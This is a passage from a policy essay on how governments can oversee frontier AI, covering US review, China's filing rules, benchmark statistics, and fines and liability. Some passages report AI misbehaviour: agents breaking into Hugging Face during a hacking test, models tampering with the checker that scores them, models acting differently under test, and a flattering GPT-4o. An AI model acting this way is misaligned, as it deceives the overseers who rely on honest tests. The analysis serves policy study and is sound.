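| Appeal | None in the order, which creates no enforceable rights | Very limited |

The last entry reflects the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but it can't ask a judge to decide whether the agency weighed the evidence sensibly.

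The framework lets a developer release a covered model without anyone's consent, so it is not pre-approval in law. The directive ordered Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, which was already in use, but it also temporarily created pre-approval, because Anthropic could not restore the model to any customer until the government agreed. Even after the controls ended, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on which further partners would get the model.

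Whether the system is "de facto" licensing, as Conner describes it, depends on what happens to a developer that refuses. De Mooy suspects that the companies cooperate because they expect resistance to harm them more than compliance. A shutdown can do more harm than a review even if it is shorter. Fable was offline for 19 days and a review can take 30, but a developer can schedule a review alongside its own final tests, whereas a shutdown cuts off customers who have already built products on the model, and nobody knows in advance how long it will last. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release dates should allow for the 30 days. The law firm also thinks the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

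The system doesn't give developers the certainty that makes licences valuable to companies. A drug company with an approval can be fairly confident of selling its drug until new evidence of harm appears, and the regulator must then justify withdrawing the approval. Anthropic let government testers examine Fable's safeguards and still lost the model three days after launch. A developer that cooperates therefore bears most of the burden of pre-approval and gets little of the certainty. This may be why Anthropic, while objecting to the directive, said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

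The Fable case tells the public little about how well reviewers catch errors. The pre-release testers seem to have missed the bypass that the Amazon researchers found, but they may instead have seen similar ones and judged them minor, which would be defensible if Anthropic's later tests are right. The public can't tell which without the testers' reports. The case does show that the government's strongest power was its ability to switch the model off after release. That power would have been of very little use if Anthropic had published the weights on June 9.

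### The reviewer's capacity and independence

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in the autumn. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The FDA's budget is several hundred times as large, although the FDA oversees thousands of products and CAISSI perhaps a few dozen models. The comparison also leaves out the NSA, which leads the hacking benchmark, has far greater resources than CAISSI and does not publish its budget.

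CAISI's leadership has been unstable. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the head of CAISI's parent institute took over as acting director. In November, the Associated Press found that CAISI still had no permanent head and that other staff had left too. High turnover matters because testers improve with each model they examine, and little of what they learn reaches anyone else if they don't publish it.

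According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told the center to stop issuing public reports within days of the June order. Members of Congress began asking about the lack of public reports in August. By then, OpenAI, one of the companies under review, had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

The White House has also become more directly involved with the center. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

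Critics worry that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass favored companies. Others think the move could bring CAISI more influence and funding. Both could happen, and more funding would not make up for a loss of independence. The Boeing 737 MAX showed that a reviewer with the formal power to refuse approval can still fail if the people who understand the product can't get their concerns acted on.

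### What should stay secret

There are good reasons to keep some of this process classified. A realistic hacking test may contain unpatched flaws in real software that attackers could exploit. The tests could also reveal what the NSA can do. Developers who knew the exact tasks could train a model to do badly on them, keeping it below the threshold without making it safer. Developers also have secrets to protect, and the Congressional Research Service warns that a government store of sensitive model details would attract spies and criminals.

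These reasons apply mainly to the contents of the tests. De Mooy accepts that pre-release security review is reasonable in principle and that some technical detail should stay classified. But she points out that the government has for decades published export-control thresholds, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods secret.

She therefore asks for published categories of dangerous capability, a maximum review period, and release by default if that period ends without a decision. Each review would end in one of a fixed set of decisions, with written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another authority. The public would get yearly statistics on the number, length and outcomes of reviews.

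Release by default is the most questionable of these proposals. It protects developers from an agency that never answers, but a reviewer with few staff and a fixed deadline may let a dangerous model through because nobody had time to finish the review. The FDA's 60-day rule worked against thalidomide only because Frances Kelsey could restart the 60 days by asking for better evidence. An AI deadline would need a similar provision, with some limit on how often the reviewer can use it. The other proposals would do little harm to security, since an attacker is unlikely to benefit from knowing that a review took 24 days.

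The US government changed its organisation more than its rules in the autumn. President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the force started work in mid-October on a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents. In early December, officials met the companies that had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary pact on internal controls and auditing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they set for carrying out the pact.

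Congress could replace all this with a statute. Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act that would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, went further and called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Both were still proposals on December 1.

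### China's filing system

In China, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before it offers certain generative AI services to the public. Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, this requirement applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes ordinary chatbots.

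Formally, a filing is only a notification. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, to which Article 17 refers, let a company file up to ten working days after it starts a service. But the CAC also runs a separate, stricter filing process for generative AI, and companies wait for it to finish before they open to the public. Baidu, for example, showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on August 31, when the regulator cleared a first group of companies. China's filing process for generative AI is therefore close to pre-approval, while review in the United States is officially voluntary but somewhat less so in practice.

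The company first tests its own model or hires someone to do so. It then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and information about its training data. Provincial officials examine the file and try out the model themselves, then pass the application to the CAC in Beijing. A company that builds a product on a model that has already been through this process usually needs only a simpler local registration, so the regulator doesn't have to review the same model hundreds of times.

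The tests have fixed pass marks, set in a 2024 technical document, TC260-003. Most of them carry over to the current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination, and violations of privacy and commercial law. The company must write at least 2,000 questions covering these risks, draw at least 1,000 at random, and show that at least 90 percent of the model's answers are acceptable.

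To test refusals separately, the company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and another 500 that it should answer, and draws at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first sample and no more than 5 percent of the second. Setting both limits is sensible, because with only the first, a company could pass by building a model that refused almost everything.

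China's system shows that approval can be based on benchmarks. The regulator sets the required results in advance, as in a benchmark arrangement, but the company has to wait for a decision instead of judging its own compliance and risking a fine. Officials also keep some discretion because they ask their own questions. An employee of one AI company told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company had failed its first attempt for reasons that were not very clear, and that the whole process took months. Evidently the company could not learn everything it needed to know from the published pass marks. But the surprise questions also make it harder to pass by training a model on the answers to a familiar list.

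The delays have not kept Chinese AI off the market. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted filings for 302 services. It publishes the names of the services it accepts but not those it rejects, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it refuses or judge whether the refusals were right.

The pass marks are much too loose to guard against serious errors. A model can answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still pass. With only 300 questions, a model that would refuse 93 percent of the time, below the required 95 percent, would still pass by chance about one time in ten. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 requests, a tester would need to ask about 3,000 questions without a failure.

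A pass rate also counts every failure equally, a problem that larger samples would not solve. An insulting answer lowers the score as much as usable instructions for attacking a power station. This is tolerable when the regulator mainly wants to control what chatbots tell the public, as with most of the 31 risks, but not when one answer could do enormous harm.

The Interim Measures also leave out the deployments that are hardest to supervise. They do not apply to a company that uses a model internally without offering it to the public in China. Because they regulate services, they also do not directly cover the publication of weights, although several leading Chinese developers publish theirs. A company can therefore need the regulator's clearance to run a chatbot but not, under these rules, to publish the weights of the model behind it.

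## Performance benchmarks set in advance

China's pass marks are an example of performance-based regulation, in which a government sets a result and each company decides how to reach it. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2002), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, contrast this with a design standard, which specifies exactly what companies must do. Performance-based rules are more flexible, because a company can look for the cheapest way to get the result and the rule doesn't become obsolete when someone invents a better way. But somebody has to be able to measure the result, which is hard with frontier AI. Most of the recent AI laws avoid this problem by letting developers write their own benchmarks.

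### Four kinds of safety rule

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, sorts safety rules into four kinds in *Coglianese NAS Regulatory Design Presentation*. A prescriptive rule requires a specific action, such as running every request through a filter. A performance-based rule requires a specific result, such as a model that produces working attack code in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. Management-based regulation requires the company to plan how it will deal with a problem as a whole. A general duty requires the company to avoid the harm by whatever means it chooses, and often makes it liable if it fails.

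Performance-based rules can be loose or tight. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of plants beside a railway. A loose rule prohibits plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, while a tight rule requires them to be at least three feet from the track. An inspector can enforce the tight rule with just a tape measure, but it would allow a dry bush four feet away that was about to catch fire. The loose rule covers the bush, but the railway and the inspector may disagree about what counts as a hazard.

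A rule can also be so strict that it leaves only one feasible way to comply. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* quotes a warning from the White House budget office that such a rule is not really a performance standard. A limit on AI misuse that only one company's filter could meet would be an example.

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer studied the use of such regulation in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. They concluded that it can work well when companies differ a lot from one another and regulators have trouble monitoring what they produce. However, regulators have to get involved at several stages of a company's work, and it is often unclear what counts as "good management". Frontier developers are fewer and more alike than food factories, but the harms that worry legislators most are rare and have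 mostly not happened yet, so regulators have little to monitor.

### What current laws require

California's SB 53 is mostly management-based. A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that includes the capability thresholds at which it thinks a model could pose a catastrophic risk and the precautions it will take in response. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address objections.

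The developer must also comply with the framework it has written or risk civil penalties. Its thresholds therefore become performance benchmarks with legal force, even though the developer chose them. The developer can also change them without permission, but the statute, as published by the State of California, requires it to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. If a new model exceeded a threshold, the developer could relax the threshold and release the model, and the public might learn about the change only afterwards.

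The best argument for this approach is that nobody yet knows enough to write good benchmarks for everyone. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that acting too early could entrench bad policies and acting too late could leave society exposed. Under SB 53, the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose their evidence. A government can then check that evidence and use it to write better rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. This is a reasonable first stage, provided that better rules follow.

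Company thresholds sometimes affect what a company does. OpenAI's framework has a "critical" level for hacking ability, and in August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, because of that level. Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But just before the pause, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, so the company might have paused even without a threshold.

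In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California law, by releasing a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the "high" level for hacking. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only when a model had that level of hacking ability "in conjunction with" an ability to act alone for long periods. OpenAI conceded that its wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, a developer that explains what its limit means on release day has not really fixed the limit in advance.

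Legislators' definitions can have gaps too. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

New York considered a stricter kind of rule and then dropped it. The original RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". In Coglianese's terms, this was a general duty, and a court could have found a release unreasonable even if the developer had met all of its own thresholds. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments in March removed the prohibition,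 along with a yearly independent audit, and copied most of the framework requirements from California. A developer that writes a weak framework and follows it will probably comply with the amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, although people the developer harms may still be able to sue.

Unlike California, New York requires large developers to register with a new office in the state's financial regulator before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The office can also make rules, including requirements for further reporting. It could use this power to make frameworks easier to compare, but the law does not clearly let it set a common limit.

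The European Union comes closer to a performance benchmark. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to things like public safety. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply, but following it is not conclusive proof of compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists four risks that developers who sign must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

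For each of these risks, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability and explains which it considers acceptable and why. It then adds a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities and its safeguards may fail. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. Unlike SB 53, the Code specifies what a developer must do when a model misses the benchmark.

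The developer still decides what is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the Code at least prevents developers from adjusting their tolerance to suit a particular release, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* similarly praises it for making them commit in advance. Both may overstate how much the Code constrains developers. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer has until two weeks before putting a model on the market to confirm its framework, and by then it will usually have plenty of test results. It can also update the framework later if it records what it changed and why, and shows the European AI Office the new version within five business days.

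### What a usable benchmark must specify

In the first section, the overseer set a limit of 1 in 1,000 prohibited requests for Marlin, the hypothetical hacking model. That limit was incomplete because it did not specify how certain the result had to be or who would run the tests. A usable benchmark needs six parts, and the laws leave several of them to the developer.

| | A complete benchmark for Marlin | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
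|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Outsiders use Marlin to attack computers | Catastrophic risk, as defined in the statute | Four listed risks, plus others the developer identifies |
| Measure | Share of prohibited requests that produce working attack code, in one message or many | Developer chooses | Developer chooses, but tiers must be measurable and refer to capabilities |
| Limit | 1 in 1,000 | Developer chooses | Developer chooses and must justify |
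| Confidence | 95 percent | Not specified | Developer sets an "appropriate" safety margin |
| Tester | An outside laboratory, with requests Tidewater has not seen | Developer, which must describe its use of third parties | Developer, with a role for independent evaluators |
| After a miss | Tidewater holds or withdraws Marlin, and pays a fine if it has released it | Whatever the developer's framework provides | Developer holds back, restricts or withdraws the model, then reassesses it |

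Measuring performance is usually the hardest part of setting a benchmark. Coglianese and colleagues point out that an inspector can monitor the smoke from a chimney continuously, but a nuclear plant's record of meltdowns would come too late to be useful. For rare catastrophes, regulators have to predict performance, often with a computer simulation. If they must also approve the simulation, the company may lose much of the freedom that the performance standard was meant to give it.

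AI benchmarks therefore limit something that happens before a catastrophe, such as a model acquiring a dangerous skill or a safeguard failing. The link between that event and a catastrophe is itself a prediction. Suppose the public sends a model a million prohibited requests a year and its safeguards fail once in 100,000. The model will help with about ten of them. Whether this leads to a catastrophe depends on who sent those requests and what else the senders need, which no one can learn by testing the safeguards.

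### How many tests a limit requires

Even if the measure is a good one, proving that a failure is rare takes a great many tests. Suppose that a model fails with probability p each time and that the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials that a model failing at that rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of a perfect record:

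(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

For small values of p, the solution is approximately n = 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000.

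Each failure during the test raises the number of trials needed. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total with one failure and about 6,300 with two. The rate that Tidewater measured for single messages, 0.4 in 1,000, might therefore pass or fail depending on the size of the test. Four failures in 10,000 trials would be enough to show that the true rate is under the limit, but two in 5,000 would not, because the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3 in 1,000.

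The calculation also assumes that the developer runs the test once. A model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the developer can run the test privately 14 times and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 51 percent. A benchmark should therefore require the developer to register each test before running it, or to have someone else run it.

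An expert who spent ten minutes checking each of 300,000 answers would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Developers would have to use software to do most of the grading, and the software makes mistakes. If it detects only half of the failures, finding none in 300,000 trials shows only that the failure rate is below 2 in 100,000.

The trials may not be independent either. Suppose a tester writes 300 dangerous requests and has a computer rephrase each one 1,000 times. That produces 300,000 prompts, but a model that refuses one version of a request is likely to refuse the others. With even a modest correlation of 0.1 between versions, a standard correction reduces the 300,000 prompts to the equivalent of about 3,000 independent trials. The tester could then claim only a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times weaker than the claim 300,000 independent trials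 would support.

Most importantly, the tests must resemble real use. Suppose that Marlin never fails when a prohibited request comes in a single message but fails 6 times in 1,000 in long conversations, and that 5 percent of prohibited requests come in long conversations. Its overall failure rate is then 30 in 100,000. A test of 300,000 single messages would find no failures and lead the tester to conclude that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, and more tests of the same kind would only make the tester more confident in that wrong conclusion. The actual rate would also rise over time as attackers discovered that long conversations work and used them more.

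This limits how well benchmarks can catch serious errors. They work best for failures that are fairly common and easy to recognise. If a one-in-a-million failure could be catastrophic, testing for it directly is impractical, and the developer has to combine tests with other evidence, such as monitoring, several independent safeguards and an analysis of how an attack might proceed. A case-by-case reviewer would have the same difficulty with such rare failures. But a reviewer who suspected a problem with long conversations could try a few hundred of them, and would quickly find it if the failure rate were 6 in 1,000.

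### When the score is misleading

A benchmark can mismeasure the ability it is meant to test. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems with automatic checks on each solution, was for a time the most popular measure of AI programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4 percent of those problems had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, so a flawless programmer could have failed 82 of the 500. Models had also seen some of the problems during training, which would have inflated their scores. OpenAI's other audit that year found faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult successor.

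Which of these errors is worse depends on what the benchmark is for. If a high score means that a model is dangerous, faulty checks are worse, because they make the model look safer than it is and could lead to it being released when it shouldn't be. If a high score means that the safeguards work, it is worse for the model to have already seen the questions.

The score can also depend on what counts as success. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026 it gave a range for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the estimate depended heavily on how it scored the model's attempts, and it did not consider the figures robust. Scoring is hard when a model finds a loophole, for instance by tampering with the program that checks its work. A tester might call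 this a failure because the model didn't do the task, or treat it as evidence of an unwelcome skill. If a regulator had set a limit within METR's range, the scoring rule would have determined whether GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded it.

The software around a model can matter just as much. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models from different companies, which is fair because every model is tested with the same standard software. But a safety benchmark should use the higher score, because an attacker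 would choose whatever software worked best.

Test suites also become obsolete quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no frontier model had scored above 1 percent. The hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, lasted slightly longer. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025, and by September 2026 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version. Once every new model gets nearly everything right, regulators can't use the test to determine which of them is more dangerous.

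A good reason to keep the performance benchmark separate from the test suite is that the suite can become too easy. If a law capped hacking scores at 50 percent on a named suite, legislators would have to amend it each time that happened. If it instead limited how often a model gives attackers working code, testers could replace their questions without a change in the law. The EU Code deals with part of the problem by requiring developers to define at least one risk tier that their model has not reached.

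The benchmark approach also requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behavior without a fixed list of questions. A model can meet every limit and still do harm that nobody thought to measure, as when OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. But a developer can hardly fail an open-ended test unless someone has the authority to decide that a surprising result is serious enough to stop the release. The benchmark approach therefore needs some of the judgement that pre-approval provides.

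### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a hard case for supporters of benchmarks, because the limit was precise and the cars met it in the official test. American law limited exhaust pollution, and a laboratory test checked whether each model complied. Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect the test and reduce their emissions while it lasted. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

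In The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese calls it shocking that regulators took so many years to discover Volkswagen's deception. The first of the cars involved went on sale in the United States in 2008, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. Regulators found out only because a small non-profit group had paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagens on the road.

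In a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Coglianese and Jennifer Nash argue that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could readily have anticipated Volkswagen's deception from its experience with diesel truck engines in the 1990s. Those engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. They passed, but on the road their computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mixture for better performance and produced more pollution. The EPA sued in 1998. Coglianese and Nash report that the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, then the agency's largest settlement.

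A narrow test can cause harm even when companies don't cheat. American carmakers designed their first airbags to pass crash tests with dummies the size of an average man. The airbags protected many people, but they also killed children and small adults in otherwise minor accidents because they inflated too forcefully for smaller bodies. Regulators then added dummies of other sizes. An AI developer that trains its model to refuse the kinds of requests in the official test could make the same mistake. A model may also behave differently when it is tested, even if nobody programmed it to.

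The EPA had a veto over Volkswagen's diesels, since a carmaker needs the agency's certificate before it can sell a new model in the United States. But the agency certified the diesels because it relied on the same laboratory test. The veto became useful after road tests revealed the problem. According to the EPA's 2015 notice of violation, Volkswagen confessed only when regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels until it explained the road results.

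The equivalent of a road test for an AI model is for someone the developer doesn't control to measure what it does for real users. Anyone can buy a car and attach an instrument to its exhaust. Outside researchers can also buy access to a publicly available model, but the developer may close their accounts if they try to misuse it. The EU Code therefore requires developers to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe. Developers must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days. These protections are useful and would shorten the time that a flawed model stayed in use, but they begin only once the model is on the market, so they would not prevent its release.

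Internal use is more like a car that never leaves the factory grounds, where no outsider can test it without the company's permission.

### The case for fixing the standard in advance

The strongest reason to use benchmarks despite these failures is that developers can plan for them. If Tidewater knows in January that Marlin must stay below 1 in 1,000, it can design the training and safeguards to meet that limit, and drop an approach that isn't working before spending much money on it. Anthropic had no such limit to plan for before the government made it withdraw Claude Fable 5.

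Companies can also find better solutions if nobody tells them which to use. Coglianese makes the general point that companies know more about their products than any regulator can. Tidewater might meet its limit by retraining Marlin, filtering its answers or checking users' identities. A rule requiring a particular filter would discourage the company from trying anything else and would probably be out of date within a year.

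Coglianese and colleagues note that some small companies would rather have precise instructions than pay to work out how to reach a target. They also report a suggestion that design standards may be preferable where the risk is high and existing technology is known to work. The security of model weights may be an example, since measures such as encryption and strict limits on staff access are well understood, and a company can't wait for a theft to find out whether it has met its target. A sensible set of rules could prescribe some security measures and use performance benchmarks for the model's safeguards.

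Equal treatment is another advantage, but only if every developer faces the same limit. The California, New York and EU rules let each company choose its own thresholds, which largely removes this advantage. A cautious company that sets a low threshold may have to delay a release while a rival with a similar model goes ahead, even though both have followed the rules. Over time this would pressure the cautious company to relax its threshold. A common limit, even a fairly lenient one, would reduce that pressure.

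Benchmarks also leave officials less room to favor their friends or punish companies they dislike. An official can't easily hold back a model that has met a published limit, or excuse one that hasn't. Somebody still has to choose the limit, and companies will lobby over it, as the removal of audits from both the California and New York laws suggests. But legislators or regulators who set a limit in public, before they know which models it will affect, have less opportunity for favoritism than an official who decides on one company's application in private. This advantage is weaker when the limit is vague. If a rule requires only that risks be "acceptable", the official who interprets it has nearly as much discretion as one who grants licences.

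There is little evidence on how these advantages and dangers balance in practice. Several participants in the 2002 workshop that Coglianese and colleagues summarise thought that performance standards were usually better than design standards, but acknowledged that few studies had tested the claim. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) still found the arguments for performance standards largely theoretical. He wants governments to keep them as an option but look closely at how each one will be enforced. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, advises agencies to consider large penalties where companies are likely to cheat or where cheating would do a lot of harm. Both conditions could hold in frontier AI, where a developer runs most of the tests on its own computers and may gain billions of dollars from releasing a model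 a few months early.

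## Making the developer bear the cost of its errors

If a developer expects to pay for a wrong release, it has a reason to do its own search for errors, as Tidewater's managers might do with Marlin. In some ways they are better placed to find errors than a reviewer, since they know how they trained the model and can test it for months. But they will probably look only if the expected penalty exceeds what the company gains by not looking.

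### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as a choice that people make by weighing what they gain against the punishment they expect. Suppose that a developer gains g by releasing a model that misses its benchmark, and that it then has a probability p of paying a penalty F. If it cares only about its average profit, it will hold the model back when the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain:

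pF ≥ g

The chance of detection, p, therefore has to be at least g/F. Detection means that the overseer discovers the violation and successfully enforces the penalty. If the overseer has a 40 percent chance of discovering a violation and a 50 percent chance of then winning in court, p is only 20 percent.

Suppose Tidewater has an annual turnover of $50 billion and would gain $300 million by releasing Marlin early with its flaw unrepaired. A fine of 3 percent of turnover, the maximum in the European Union, would be $1.5 billion, so a 20 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter the early release. With a fine of $1 million, the maximum in California, Tidewater would still gain $299 million even if it were certain to be caught.

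| Maximum fine | Amount for Tidewater | Detection needed to offset a $300 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| EU: 3 percent of worldwide turnover | $1.5 billion | 20 percent |
| California: $1 million per violation | $1 million | Even certain detection is too little |
| New York, from January 2027: $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million at most | Even certain detection is too little |
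| New York's original law: $10 million, then $30 million | $30 million at most | Even certain detection is too little |
| California's vetoed 2024 bill: 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $300 million at most, if training used $1 billion of computing | 100 percent, and only for a repeat violation |

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the EU fine applies to a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. For smaller companies, the maximum is €15 million if that is more than 3 percent of turnover. The Commission has had the power to impose the fine since August 2026. It must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, so the fine will often be below the maximum. If the Commission fined Tidewater a fifth of the maximum, detection would have to be certain for the fine to deter a violation.

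A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million among the changes to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a similar cut in New York. The table shows that the cuts made little difference to a developer like Tidewater, because the original fines were also far too small. California's vetoed 2024 bill, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares with the later law, tied the fine to the cost of computing, which brought it much closer to being large enough.

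An attorney general could try to multiply the fine by counting many violations, since California did not define how to count them, but would have to prove 300 to match Tidewater's gain. Making the developer hand over its gain would help more, but not enough on its own, because a developer that loses only its gain when caught is no worse off for having tried. If Tidewater had to hand over the $300 million and pay the $1 million fine, the chance of detection would still have to reach 99.7 percent for the expected penalty to match the gain.

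The cheapest way for the government to meet Becker's condition seems to be very large fines and very few auditors, because raising a fine costs it almost nothing. If auditors caught only 1 violation in 100, a fine of $30 billion would in theory deter Tidewater, but courts would hesitate to impose it, and the company might not be able to pay.

### Lawsuits and insurance

A fine punishes a company for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Tort liability makes it compensate the people it hurts, so it can apply even to a developer that has followed its own safety framework. For liability to work, victims must notice the harm, trace it to a particular model and convince a court that the developer is responsible. To make the developer weigh the whole harm, the damages should equal the harm divided by the chance that a victim succeeds. If a release does $2 billion of harm and a claim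 has a one-in-four chance of succeeding, the damages should be $8 billion.

Victims can most easily link their harm to a particular model when it talked to them directly. After her 14-year-old son's suicide, a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google. A federal judge in Florida let the lawsuit go ahead in May 2025, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The family had the boy's conversations with the chatbot. A hospital that loses its records to a hacker may never learn that an AI model wrote the attack code, let alone which one.

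Even if the hospital finds out, the developer can blame the hacker. New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible. It also gives private citizens no right to sue over violations of the state's frontier AI law, so they have to rely on ordinary tort law. The EU has made lawsuits somewhat easier with a new product liability directive that covers software, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect too hard to prove.

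Compulsory insurance would commit an insurer to compensating the developer's victims, giving it a financial stake in the developer's safety before anything goes wrong. For this to encourage care, the insurer has to observe how careful the developer is and charge it more if it is careless. If the insurer can't tell, a careless developer pays the same premium as a careful one and has less reason to take care than if it had no insurance.

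Cristian Trout, who studies AI insurance, proposed in 2024 that governments copy some of the liability rules for nuclear power. American reactor operators must buy $500 million of private insurance and jointly cover larger losses up to about $16 billion. Trout would require frontier developers to insure against a defined class of catastrophe, for which they would be liable even if they had been careful. Their liability would be capped, as it is for reactor operators, which would make the risk insurable but leave losses above the cap to the public.

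Insurers have so far been wary. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one source put the figure much lower. The next month it reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from corporate policies. Some newer firms see a market, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025. It audits AI agents against its own safety standard and insures the businesses that sell them. This model is promising for ordinary mistakes, such as an agent giving customers wrong prices, because they happen often enough for insurers to learn from them, but insurers have no such record for catastrophes.

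### Pay, whistleblowers and privileges

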